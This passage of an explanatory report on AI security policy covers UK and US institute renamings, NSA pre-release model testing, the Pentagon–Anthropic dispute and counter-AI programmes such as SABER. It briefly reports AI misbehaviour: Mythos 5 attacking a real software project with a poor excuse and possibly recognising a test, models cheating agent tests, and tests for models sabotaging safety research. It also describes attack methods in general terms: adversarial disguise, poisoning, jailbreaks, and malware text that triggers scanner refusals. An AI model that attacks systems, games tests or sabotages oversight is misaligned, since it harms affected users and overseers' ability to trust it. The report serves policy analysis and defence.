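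Verification will probably work better for large companies than for a student or a volunteer who maintains free software. It also doesn't stop attackers who use models without such checks. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that anyone can download comparable Chinese models, so restrictions on American ones gain a few months at most. Those months could be valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems, but they need access to the restricted models to do that. In June 2026, nearly 150 security leaders objected for a related reason to US government limits on two Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

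### Secrecy and outside research

A developer that fears theft wants few people to know how its models work, but outside researchers need that knowledge to check its safety claims. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), sets out what it would take to protect a developer's methods, as opposed to its model weights. Weights are a large file on a server, whereas an employee can give away a good training method in a few sentences of conversation.

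The report describes five levels of protection. At the second, staff share sensitive research only with teams that need it, and the developer limits what its public interfaces reveal. At the fourth, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers, the developer also reviews what employees publish and restricts their travel and use of social media.

The risk of leaks is a reason to limit how many people know a method. If each person who knows it has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18 per cent with 20 people and 87 per cent with 200. Each outside researcher the developer lets in adds to the risk.

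But secrecy can also hold back safety. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' example of a method worth stealing is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. A thief who obtained it before publication could have made models both more useful and better aligned. If its inventors had kept it secret, other developers would presumably have released worse-behaved models for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods developers should share.

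Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) argues that distillation has helped Chinese companies catch up with American ones. Elbaum proposes giving the US military exclusive use of any new model with a breakthrough ability for a period before its public release. This might preserve a military lead, but the military would be using the model before independent researchers could test it.

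The conflict is especially clear in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A rival who sees only the answer can train another model to give that answer, but one who also sees the reasoning can train it to follow the method. The developer therefore has a reason to hide the reasoning or show only a summary. A safety researcher wants to read the full reasoning because it may show that the model recognised a test or found a poor excuse for a harmful action, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked a real software project. A summary could easily leave out that evidence.

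A developer can let selected researchers read the full reasoning on its own computers, under a contract that forbids copying. This protects the secret fairly well, but the developer chooses who examines its model and may influence what they publish. Other researchers can't repeat the work, so the public has to trust both the developer and the people it selected.

### Publishing attacks

People who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell its maker privately and publish the details later, commonly after about 90 days. The delay gives the maker time to release a fix, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the problem. Once users install the fix, the published attack no longer works on them.

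This arrangement fits AI models less well. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that when developers close one loophole in a model's safeguards, another opens. An attack on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models, so whoever finds it may have to warn many companies, any of which could leak the details. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer can't make them replace it.

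Keeping attacks secret also has dangers. Published attacks have broken many defences. Without them, hospitals and armies might have relied on defences that didn't work, while a capable attacker could have found the same weaknesses independently.

The malicious programs with comments about nuclear weapons show how hard it is to measure the harm of publication. Security companies described the trick in June 2026, and ESET later found it in the script used against Ukraine. The Russian group might have learned it from those reports. But criminals were using it before researchers wrote about it, and the threat-tracking company Dataminr found the same kind of text in a malicious program whose code was public. In their reports, the security companies also advised defenders to check what their scanners do after a refusal.

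Researchers can compromise by publishing how an attack works in general and how often it succeeds, while giving the working prompts only to developers. This makes the attack harder to copy but the findings harder to check. Political reactions may also discourage publication. According to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, a report that the safeguards on two Anthropic models could be bypassed helped prompt US export restrictions on those models.

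### Flaws that a state keeps for itself

A state that finds a flaw in its own model may keep quiet instead of warning others, because an opponent's system may have the same flaw and the opponent could read any published warning.

Intelligence agencies already face this choice with ordinary software. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before telling the company. The agency's tool for exploiting the flaw leaked in 2017, and attackers built it into WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the WannaCry attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

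A state that keeps a flaw in AI models secret may expose its own side even if the secret never leaks. Attacks often transfer between models, so a pattern that hides a truck from a foreign drone could also hide an enemy truck from the state's own drones. An opponent may also discover the flaw independently. If the chance of that is 20 per cent a year, it rises to about 49 per cent over three years.

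The flaw may also cause accidents, as with the car that misses a faded stop sign. An agency that kept the flaw secret could fix the army's vehicles, but hospitals, allies and ordinary drivers would still be using flawed models.

Keeping a flaw secret might save soldiers' lives in a war, but the opponent's next update could remove the flaw before anyone uses it. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws in ordinary software. A similar process for AI would need to consider accidents as well as attacks and include people responsible for civilian safety.

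### Escalation and less harmful attacks

Using a flaw carries a different risk. Suppose one state feeds false data to an AI system that helps another state detect incoming missiles. The system might stop working or report missiles that don't exist. Officers would have only minutes to decide whether this was an accident or an attack. They might conclude that somebody had disabled the system to strike first, and launch their own missiles.

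The attacker may not be able to predict an attack's effect, because it can't rehearse on the real system. Even an unused backdoor could be dangerous if the other state discovered it during a crisis, because it would look like preparation for war. Even the Australian essay that recommends "hybrid counter-AI" acknowledges that the risk also applies to weapons.

On the other hand, disabling an AI system can be much less harmful than the alternatives. An army might stop an attack drone by shelling its crew, or by disguising its trucks so that the drone flies past them. If the disguise works, nobody dies, and the other side has less reason to retaliate.

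The harm depends on how the system fails. A drone that mistakes a military truck for a civilian vehicle will hold its fire, but one that mistakes an ambulance for a tank may shoot. Governments may also use a cheap, bloodless attack more readily than a missile. If they used it ten times as often, each attack would have to do less than a tenth of the harm of a missile strike to reduce the total harm.

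These arguments are mostly theoretical, because no well-documented attack on an AI system has caused a conflict to escalate. The case for counter-AI is strongest against battlefield weapons that hold their fire when they fail to recognise a target, and weakest against systems that warn of nuclear attack. States could agree not to attack warning systems, but it would be hard to verify that nobody was secretly preparing to do so.

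### Which conflicts could better tools or rules remove?

Better training could recover much of the accuracy that models lose when they are made robust, and it has already reduced the safety tax in some language models. Some loss would remain in tasks where the most informative clues are also easy for an attacker to change. Network owners can already stop treating a refusal as proof that a file is safe, and better identity checks could help many defenders avoid refusals. But knowing how an attack works is useful to both attackers and defenders, so developers will still have to decide whom to trust with that knowledge.

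Supervised access and agreed delays before publication could ease the conflicts over secrecy, but not end them. Letting anyone test a safety claim makes it more convincing, but also makes secrets harder to keep. The clearest conflict of principle is over flaws that states hoard. If a state publishes a repair for its own hospitals, it can't be sure that an opponent won't use the repair too. Rules can determine who decides and put some targets off limits, but someone still has to choose between protecting people from the flaw and keeping it as a weapon.

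## What happened when governments recast AI safety as security?

Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and the United States soon set up its own inside the standards agency NIST. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name. The British institute still studies models that misbehave without any attacker. The American one never published much on that subject, and in 2026 the US government gave an intelligence agency, rather than the institute, the leading role in testing new models.

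### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The government also narrowed the institute's remit, saying it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

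The announcement plays down the change. It quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that it had focused on security from the start. But the change was real for anyone refused a loan because of a biased model. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the technology department would deal with bias through other schemes. The government broke up that department in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moves the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, but doesn't mention the work on bias.

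The announcement names only risks that involve people misusing AI. Kyle's letter adds that risks might come "from the models themselves", which is the concern of alignment research.

That research continued under the new name. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which began with about £15 million for outside researchers. In 2026 the institute tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research, investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, and looked for the same behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its stated mission, to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", is also broad enough to include alignment, because it covers risks whether or not an attacker is involved. Spending on alignment has probably grown since the change of name, but it's harder to tell whether its share of the budget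 has grown too.

### America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to rename the US institute but keep the word "safety" and largely the same responsibilities. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

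The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists six tasks for the centre, none of which mentions safety or alignment. The centre must help improve the security of AI systems and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" could exclude much alignment research, because a model that recognises it is being tested may not show the problem. The centre must also compare American systems with those of adversaries and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

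The task closest to alignment is looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. An employee could also plant a backdoor in an American model, and a model can behave badly even without a backdoor.

The centre's publications follow this list fairly closely. According to NIST, the centre has evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, begun work on standards for AI agents, and published advice on the statistics of model testing. It has also agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate models. In mid-2026 it ran a joint exercise with the British institute, as it had before the name change.

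Alignment rarely appears in the centre's announcements from before June 2025 either, so the announcements aren't evidence that the government closed a large alignment programme. They also don't show how the centre's staff divide their time. The centre's publications closest to alignment research are an article on models that cheat in tests of AI agents and recent guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation.

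After President Trump's order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the centre was renamed again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its tasks are almost the same. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, asks for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people can do without it. If 20 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 35 complete it with a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Safety researchers also study this, so part of the subject has survived two changes of name. At the time of the first change, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described it as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

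### The argument that loose words weaken defence

Some critics of these changes don't want to return to what AI companies mean by "safety". The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected as soon as Britain announced the new name. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treats the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards military use of the most advanced models, and warns that the models' weaknesses could threaten national security. Two of the institute's researchers, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), went further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that AI companies and AI safety organisations had already stripped "safety" of its engineering meaning.

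Khlaaf and Myers West begin their argument with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, held that experts should estimate a risk but society should decide how much risk to accept. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Once a limit exists, a regulator can demand evidence that a power station stays below it. Governments have not agreed on limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies have set their own instead, and justify lax ones by pointing to a race with China.

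They give examples of terms whose meanings have loosened. Safety engineers ask how a system could harm people or its surroundings in a specific application, whereas AI developers often use "safety" to mean alignment or tests for dangerous abilities, without specifying an application. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in one environment. Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to set a target for how robust a model must be. An engineer would first set the target, based on the risk that society accepts, and then write the safety case to show that the system meets it.

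The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity it means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one, but in AI it usually means trying to get harmful answers out of a model. That can reveal flaws, but it doesn't show whether an army could notice and survive an attack on a system built around the model.

The danger, in this account, is that a defence official sees a familiar term and assumes that the evidence behind it meets the usual military standard. The usual standard can be very demanding. Engineers grade protective functions on four levels, and at the strictest a function may fail no more than once in 10,000 times that it is needed. Suppose a tester wants 95 per cent confidence that a function meets this level. The tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a single failure, because a function that fails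 exactly once in 10,000 times would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05

The trials also have to resemble real use. Asking a chatbot a few thousand general questions could not support such a claim about a system that helps choose targets.

There is a strong case for stating a use and a limit, because nobody can judge whether a model is safe enough without knowing what it is for. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they treat concern about a model's own aims as speculative. They wrote before Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, and ordinary hazard analysis would need to include such behaviour.

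They also warn against ranking security threats above safety hazards, since each can cause the other, so their paper doesn't support the view that replacing "safety" with "security" would solve the problem. They think the loose use of "safety" made it easier for Vice President JD Vance to dismiss the subject as "hand-wringing", although the reliable power plants he wanted depend on safety engineering. It is hard to know how many unsafe systems have entered service as a result, because companies and armed forces keep their test results secret.

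### What a security framing can bring

Supporters of a security framing can point to practical advantages. A civilian laboratory that wants to know whether a model helps people make a nerve agent needs experts on nerve agents, and many of them work for defence ministries. Some tests also require classified information and staff with security clearance. Kyle explains in his letter that the British institute works with the defence laboratory on this kind of question.

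Governments can also use their military budgets to influence developers. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that the American government depends on models it did not build and cannot replicate. It can still offer companies large contracts and help with their security, and in return demand evidence that the models are reliable and controllable.

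Politics may matter as much as money. An American institute with "safety" in its name might not have survived under an administration that associated the word with regulation. This is only a guess, but the name planned in May 2025 shows that the word was disputed even when the duties were not.

The British institute has moved closer to the government's top decision-makers while continuing alignment research, which supports the case for a security framing. In the United States, renaming the centre gave it little new authority.

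### The NSA and tests before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of it concerns ordinary computer security. It directs agencies to strengthen their networks and creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and help distribute fixes. It also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

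The order's third section requires several agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

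Because the order's test measures only hacking ability, it would not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but could help design a biological virus or tends to deceive its users. Testing is also voluntary, so developers could withhold the models that most need it.

Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out that CAISI's parent agency is only consulted under the order. Yet CAISI already had agreements with developers and experience testing their models. The NSA has far more hacking experts, but it also gathers foreign intelligence, so it might prefer to keep some of the flaws it finds secret. OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should evaluate the models.

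Senator Mark Warner's 2026 bill, which also defines AI safety and security incidents, would go much further than the order. It would require developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a new frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before its release.

| | Executive order | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Is access compulsory? | No | Yes, with fines of at least $100,000 a day |
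| When does the government get access? | For up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | At least 21 days before release |
| What does it get? | Access, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property | Access that includes the model's weights |
| Which models are covered? | Those that pass a threshold for hacking ability | Those that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety |
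| Who helps set the threshold? | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | A new board at NIST, with members from government, AI companies and elsewhere |

The bill would let the government see more models and examine them more thoroughly. Testers who have the weights can study a model's activations, look for backdoors and retrain the model to see what it can do when it no longer refuses requests. A developer can't prevent this by limiting the testers' questions.

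But each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target, and the NSA has lost secrets before, including the tool behind WannaCry. Three weeks is also a short time to find a flaw that appears only under rare conditions. The bill doesn't let the NSA block a release because of what it finds. The agency would share security guidance, which the developer could ignore.

The fines are also oddly drafted, because they apply to each day a model is available without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance". A developer could therefore be fined for lacking advice it would be free to reject. The minimum fine comes to $3 million over 30 days, which is small for a large AI company. But before any prosecution, the developer would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access, and interrupting sales could cost far more than the fine.

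### Control after a model enters service

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the order, covers the AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and directs agencies to quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers.

Much of its content would fit in a document on safety, although it avoids the word. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and directs agencies to prioritize research on these properties. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that the system pursues given objectives, which is close to alignment. Its definition of incident response includes technical malfunctions as well as attacks, but its definition of AI security covers only the familiar properties of confidentiality,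 integrity and availability.

Its most disputed rule concerns suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system the armed forces depend on, or prevent them from using it. No one may materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

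A commander has good reason to want this rule. A supplier that could switch off a model during a battle would have power over the battle, and so would a hacker who broke into the supplier's computers. But the rule could also delay safety repairs. If a developer discovers that a model misidentifies ambulances, it must get approval before changing the model, and soldiers may keep using the faulty version while it waits.

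Opinions differ on the memorandum as a whole. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He praises the emphasis on human accountability but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry it out. The privacy organisation EPIC dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

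Steerability also leaves open whose objectives a model should pursue, and a developer's may differ from a military user's. By the time Trump signed the memorandum, the Pentagon and Anthropic had been fighting over such a difference for months.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms allowed the Pentagon to use its Claude models but barred two uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, describes them as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the head of the Pentagon, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

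President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon more often gives this label to companies suspected of links to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

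The company challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California called the designation before her "illegal and baseless" and found that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

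The Pentagon's strongest argument is that Anthropic could interfere with a model the military relies on. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the Washington court's finding that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security tasks. A developer trains the model, supplies its updates and knows it better than any customer. If the developer disapproved of an operation, it could in principle make the model refuse or work badly, and users might not discover this until they needed the model. The Pentagon can also argue that elected officials and the law, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces fight.

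Anthropic says it did no such thing. It says it announced its limits openly and declined to sell on other terms because it feared its products would be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In its petition for a rehearing, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also argues that the Pentagon did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

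Both sides can use the language of security, but limiting a model's use by contract is different from sabotaging it. A contract that forbids a use doesn't change the model, and the customer knows about the limit before signing. A secret change that made Claude fail during a mission would subvert its integrity and availability, and would be much like counter-AI by the company that built it. The Washington court accepted the fear of such sabotage as a sufficient reason to exclude a company that had insisted on contractual limits.

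A refusal that the developer has trained into the model is a safety measure when it stops someone from using the model to plan a massacre. But if it blocks a commander's legitimate request, the commander loses the use of the system, as they would after a successful attack. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by testing the model for unwanted refusals before deployment and by running a copy that the developer can't alter. Neither step would settle whether the contract should permit autonomous weapons.

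The Pentagon doesn't object to all safeguards. In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that companies "have a responsibility" to be careful with models that others could use as weapons, such as Anthropic's Mythos (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). The Pentagon therefore wants developers to limit what criminals and foreign states can do with a model, but not what the Pentagon itself can do with it. Governments take a similar position on most weapons, but the maker of a general-purpose model may still control how the model behaves after the sale.

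The label harms both sides. Anthropic loses government work, and defence contractors can't use Claude for that work. The Pentagon has had to replace a system it was using for classified tasks. The 180 days ran out in early September, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the move was still under way on 11 September and that officials expected to finish by October. Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing access to one of its leading AI companies.

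If refusing a contract term can lead to a security label, other suppliers that find a use unsafe have a reason to keep quiet. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request for a rehearing on similar grounds. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, quotes their warning that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors".

As of 20 November, the full Washington court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. A rehearing could limit the Pentagon's power to use the label against an American supplier, but it would not determine how the armed forces may use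 AI. Nguyen argues that Congress should set limits on that use by law.

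## Is counter-AI a discipline of its own?

Counter-AI deals with a distinct problem, but on the public evidence it isn't yet a discipline. Most of its results come from adversarial machine learning, and most of the institutions connected with it exist to defend AI, so they belong more naturally to AI security. There is no agreed definition of a discipline, but an established one such as cryptography would pass five tests:

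1. It has a problem that no other field fully covers.
2. It has methods of its own.
3. Its members share a body of results that they can check and build on.
4. People can train for it and find jobs in it.
5. It has institutions that outlast any one project or director.

### A problem of its own

SABER, a two-year DARPA programme, is the clearest attempt to define the problem counter-AI addresses. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says the aim is to create a red team that keeps adopting new "counter-AI techniques and tools" and tries them on the military's own driverless vehicles and drones.

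Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, defined its scope in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* by an attack's effect rather than its means. For example, hacking into a drone's camera feed is in scope if the team alters the pictures so that the drone's model mistakes a wall for open sky. Using the same access to steal the operator's emails is out of scope, because the AI still works. Using AI to break into an ordinary computer is also out of scope.

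This is a real problem, and neither neighbouring field fully covers it. Adversarial machine learning studies how models fail in general, and ordinary hacking doesn't require knowing how a model turns pictures into decisions. SABER also leaves repairs to others. The team will share its findings with the vehicles' owners, but according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the programme "is not interested in defense".

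### Methods of its own

SABER's techniques come from four existing fields: physical disguise, adversarial machine learning, hacking and electronic warfare, which includes jamming and faking signals. Bastian lists eight ways to attack a system, from changing a landscape so that the army collects misleading training pictures to probing the finished model for information. None of the eight is new, but Bastian claims that nobody had combined attacks from all four fields into one sequence, from getting access to a system to making it fail.

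The programme's way of measuring success is more distinctive. DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

R = 1 ÷ (aP + bT + cC)

P is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and money needed to produce the attack, converted to a common scale. The weights a, b and c add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters. A higher R means a more effective team.

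Suppose a driverless vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and an attack slows it to 5, so P is 0.25. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is 2.4. If the team learns to produce the same attack in half the time and at half the cost, R rises to 4. DARPA's goal is for R to rise by 40 per cent during each nine-month exercise, and the team could reach that goal without slowing the vehicle any further.

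Academic studies usually report how often an attack works, whereas this formula also gives higher scores to attacks that are quick and cheap to produce. That suits a military user, though the score depends on weights that somebody has to choose. The formula is a promising start, but it belongs to one programme and isn't yet a method that the whole field uses.

### Shared results

In 2019 Jason Matheny, a former director of the intelligence research agency IARPA, said that less than 1 per cent of AI research dealt with attacks on AI (Strout 2019, *The 3 major security threats to AI*). He called many of the techniques then in use "innocent" because their inventors hadn't had intelligent adversaries in mind. The literature on attacks on AI has since grown to many thousands of papers.

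Much of this knowledge is in public catalogues, such as the NIST catalogue and ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE launched in 2021. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its widely used list of hackers' techniques. ATLAS groups attacks on AI by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as getting access or stealing data, and adds case studies of real incidents and research demonstrations. A bank and an army can therefore describe the same attack in the same terms. Entries don't include how likely an attack is to work against a particular system, which is what a military attacker most needs to know.

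An earlier DARPA programme, *GARD* (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), looked for defences against altered inputs and produced shared tools. DARPA (2021) describes two that are public. Armory is a test-bed where researchers can run a defence against known attacks and vary the conditions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library that began outside the programme and covers evasion, poisoning and extraction. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA passed GARD's defences to the Pentagon's AI office in March 2024. GARD's tools make results easier to repeat, but neither GARD nor IARPA's TrojAI ended the contest between attack and defence, and TrojAI left the removal of backdoors unsolved.

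Results from the field are much scarcer. DARPA's *SABER* page states that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The Marines who fooled a DARPA detector came fairly close to such a demonstration, but they used a cardboard box and a fir tree. SABER is meant to supply better evidence by testing attacks made with different amounts of knowledge about the target. It covers only models that classify or control, so it will reveal little about language models. Its contractors started work in February 2026, and no results appear to be public yet.

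### Training, jobs and money

In March 2025 Bastian told potential contractors that no US defence organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and employing AI red teams, and that the department had no test ground for them. A soldier who wanted a career in counter-AI would have had no recognised qualification to work towards.

Congress has since treated the subject as a branch of cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises the relevant provisions. One requires the Pentagon to extend its cybersecurity rules with a policy on threats such as data poisoning and jailbreaks. Another adds AI to the cybersecurity training its staff already take. These provisions should produce many cybersecurity specialists who know something about AI, but few specialists in counter-AI.

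SABER also draws on older fields. DARPA encouraged bidders to bring in experts on physical security, computer vision and robotics, and said that a team skilled only in hacking could compete. Civilian employers and universities seem to prefer "AI security", "AI red-teaming" or "adversarial machine learning" to "counter-AI" in job and course titles, so a search for "counter-AI" alone would miss most people who do related work.

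Public contracts give a rough idea of the funding. HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, records an award of up to $3.9 million to BAE Systems after a competition with 51 bids. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin, and the software company Kitware won about $4 million to develop physical attacks. The three awards total about $12.6 million, which is a small sum for the Pentagon. Still, the 51 bids suggest that many companies think they have relevant skills.

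The total spent on counter-AI is much harder to find. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists BAE's work under research in the physical, engineering and life sciences. Government spending totals for that category would combine counter-AI with work in fields as different as new materials and medical devices.

### Lasting institutions

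The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center has the closest legal link to counter-AI of any institution. The agency set up the centre in 2023. Section 6504 later required the agency to have it and gave the centre its defensive duties.

Congress added to these duties in December 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The centre must write guidance to protect AI technology from theft by hostile states, and the detailed instructions also cover sabotage. The NSA must identify both weaknesses in advanced AI and the parts of the supply chain that would help a hostile state advance its own AI or compromise someone else's. It must also explain how to detect attacks and recover from them. The agency may work with companies and researchers on "model safety and security" and may provide them with computing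 power, but participation is voluntary.

The centre's advice is mainly for people who own or use AI systems. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the centre's first release, in April 2024, covered how to safely deploy AI systems built by others. According to the NSA, guidance on protecting training data followed in May 2025. The agency has since issued guidance, alone or jointly, on industrial equipment, AI agents and the software that connects models to other programs. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* describes a March 2026 document on the AI supply chain, which partly overlaps with section 6601.

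The AI centre may not keep its present form. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported in September that the agency was creating a new division for AI and that the future of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was unclear. The law places the AI centre inside the Collaboration Center, and in October the NSA's website still listed it there, under the new name Super Intelligence Security Center. The agency's director may close the AI centre from December 2027.

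Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute may offer more continuity. In late 2023 it created an AI Security Incident Response Team, which analyses attacks on AI systems, takes public reports of weaknesses and researches how to fix them. The institute has run a similar centre for ordinary computer systems since 1988. Lucariello's *Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team* quotes the institute's director, Paul Nielsen, calling the work a "rapidly emerging discipline". But Nielsen is describing AI security, and the team exists to help the owners of AI systems.

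Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with an initial £8.22 million of government money. The partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ, the defence science laboratory, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the body now called the AI Security Institute. The laboratory studies how AI affects national security, including attacks that use AI and attacks on it.

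Security and safety specialists often meet in such institutions. In October 2026 the NSA's centre and NIST's AI centre issued joint guidance on incidents in which AI agents act outside their user's intent, a central concern of AI safety (NSA, 2026). Researchers from companies' safety teams have also worked on studies of poisoning and prompt injection. These examples show that the two groups cooperate, but not how often. Citation counts would be better evidence. If security papers made up 20 per cent of the relevant literature but only 5 per cent of the papers that safety researchers cited, the two groups would be working largely apart.

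### The view that counter-AI is a mixture of older trades

A sceptic could describe counter-AI as adversarial machine learning combined with electronic warfare, deception and counterintelligence. Suppose an army wants an enemy's drones to ignore its fuel trucks. Each step of the plan falls to experts in an existing field. Machine learning specialists design a pattern that the drones' model will misclassify. Electronic warfare officers jam the drones' radios so that no human pilot can correct the mistake. Deception planners park decoys elsewhere for the drones to find, and counterintelligence officers stop the enemy from learning about the plan.

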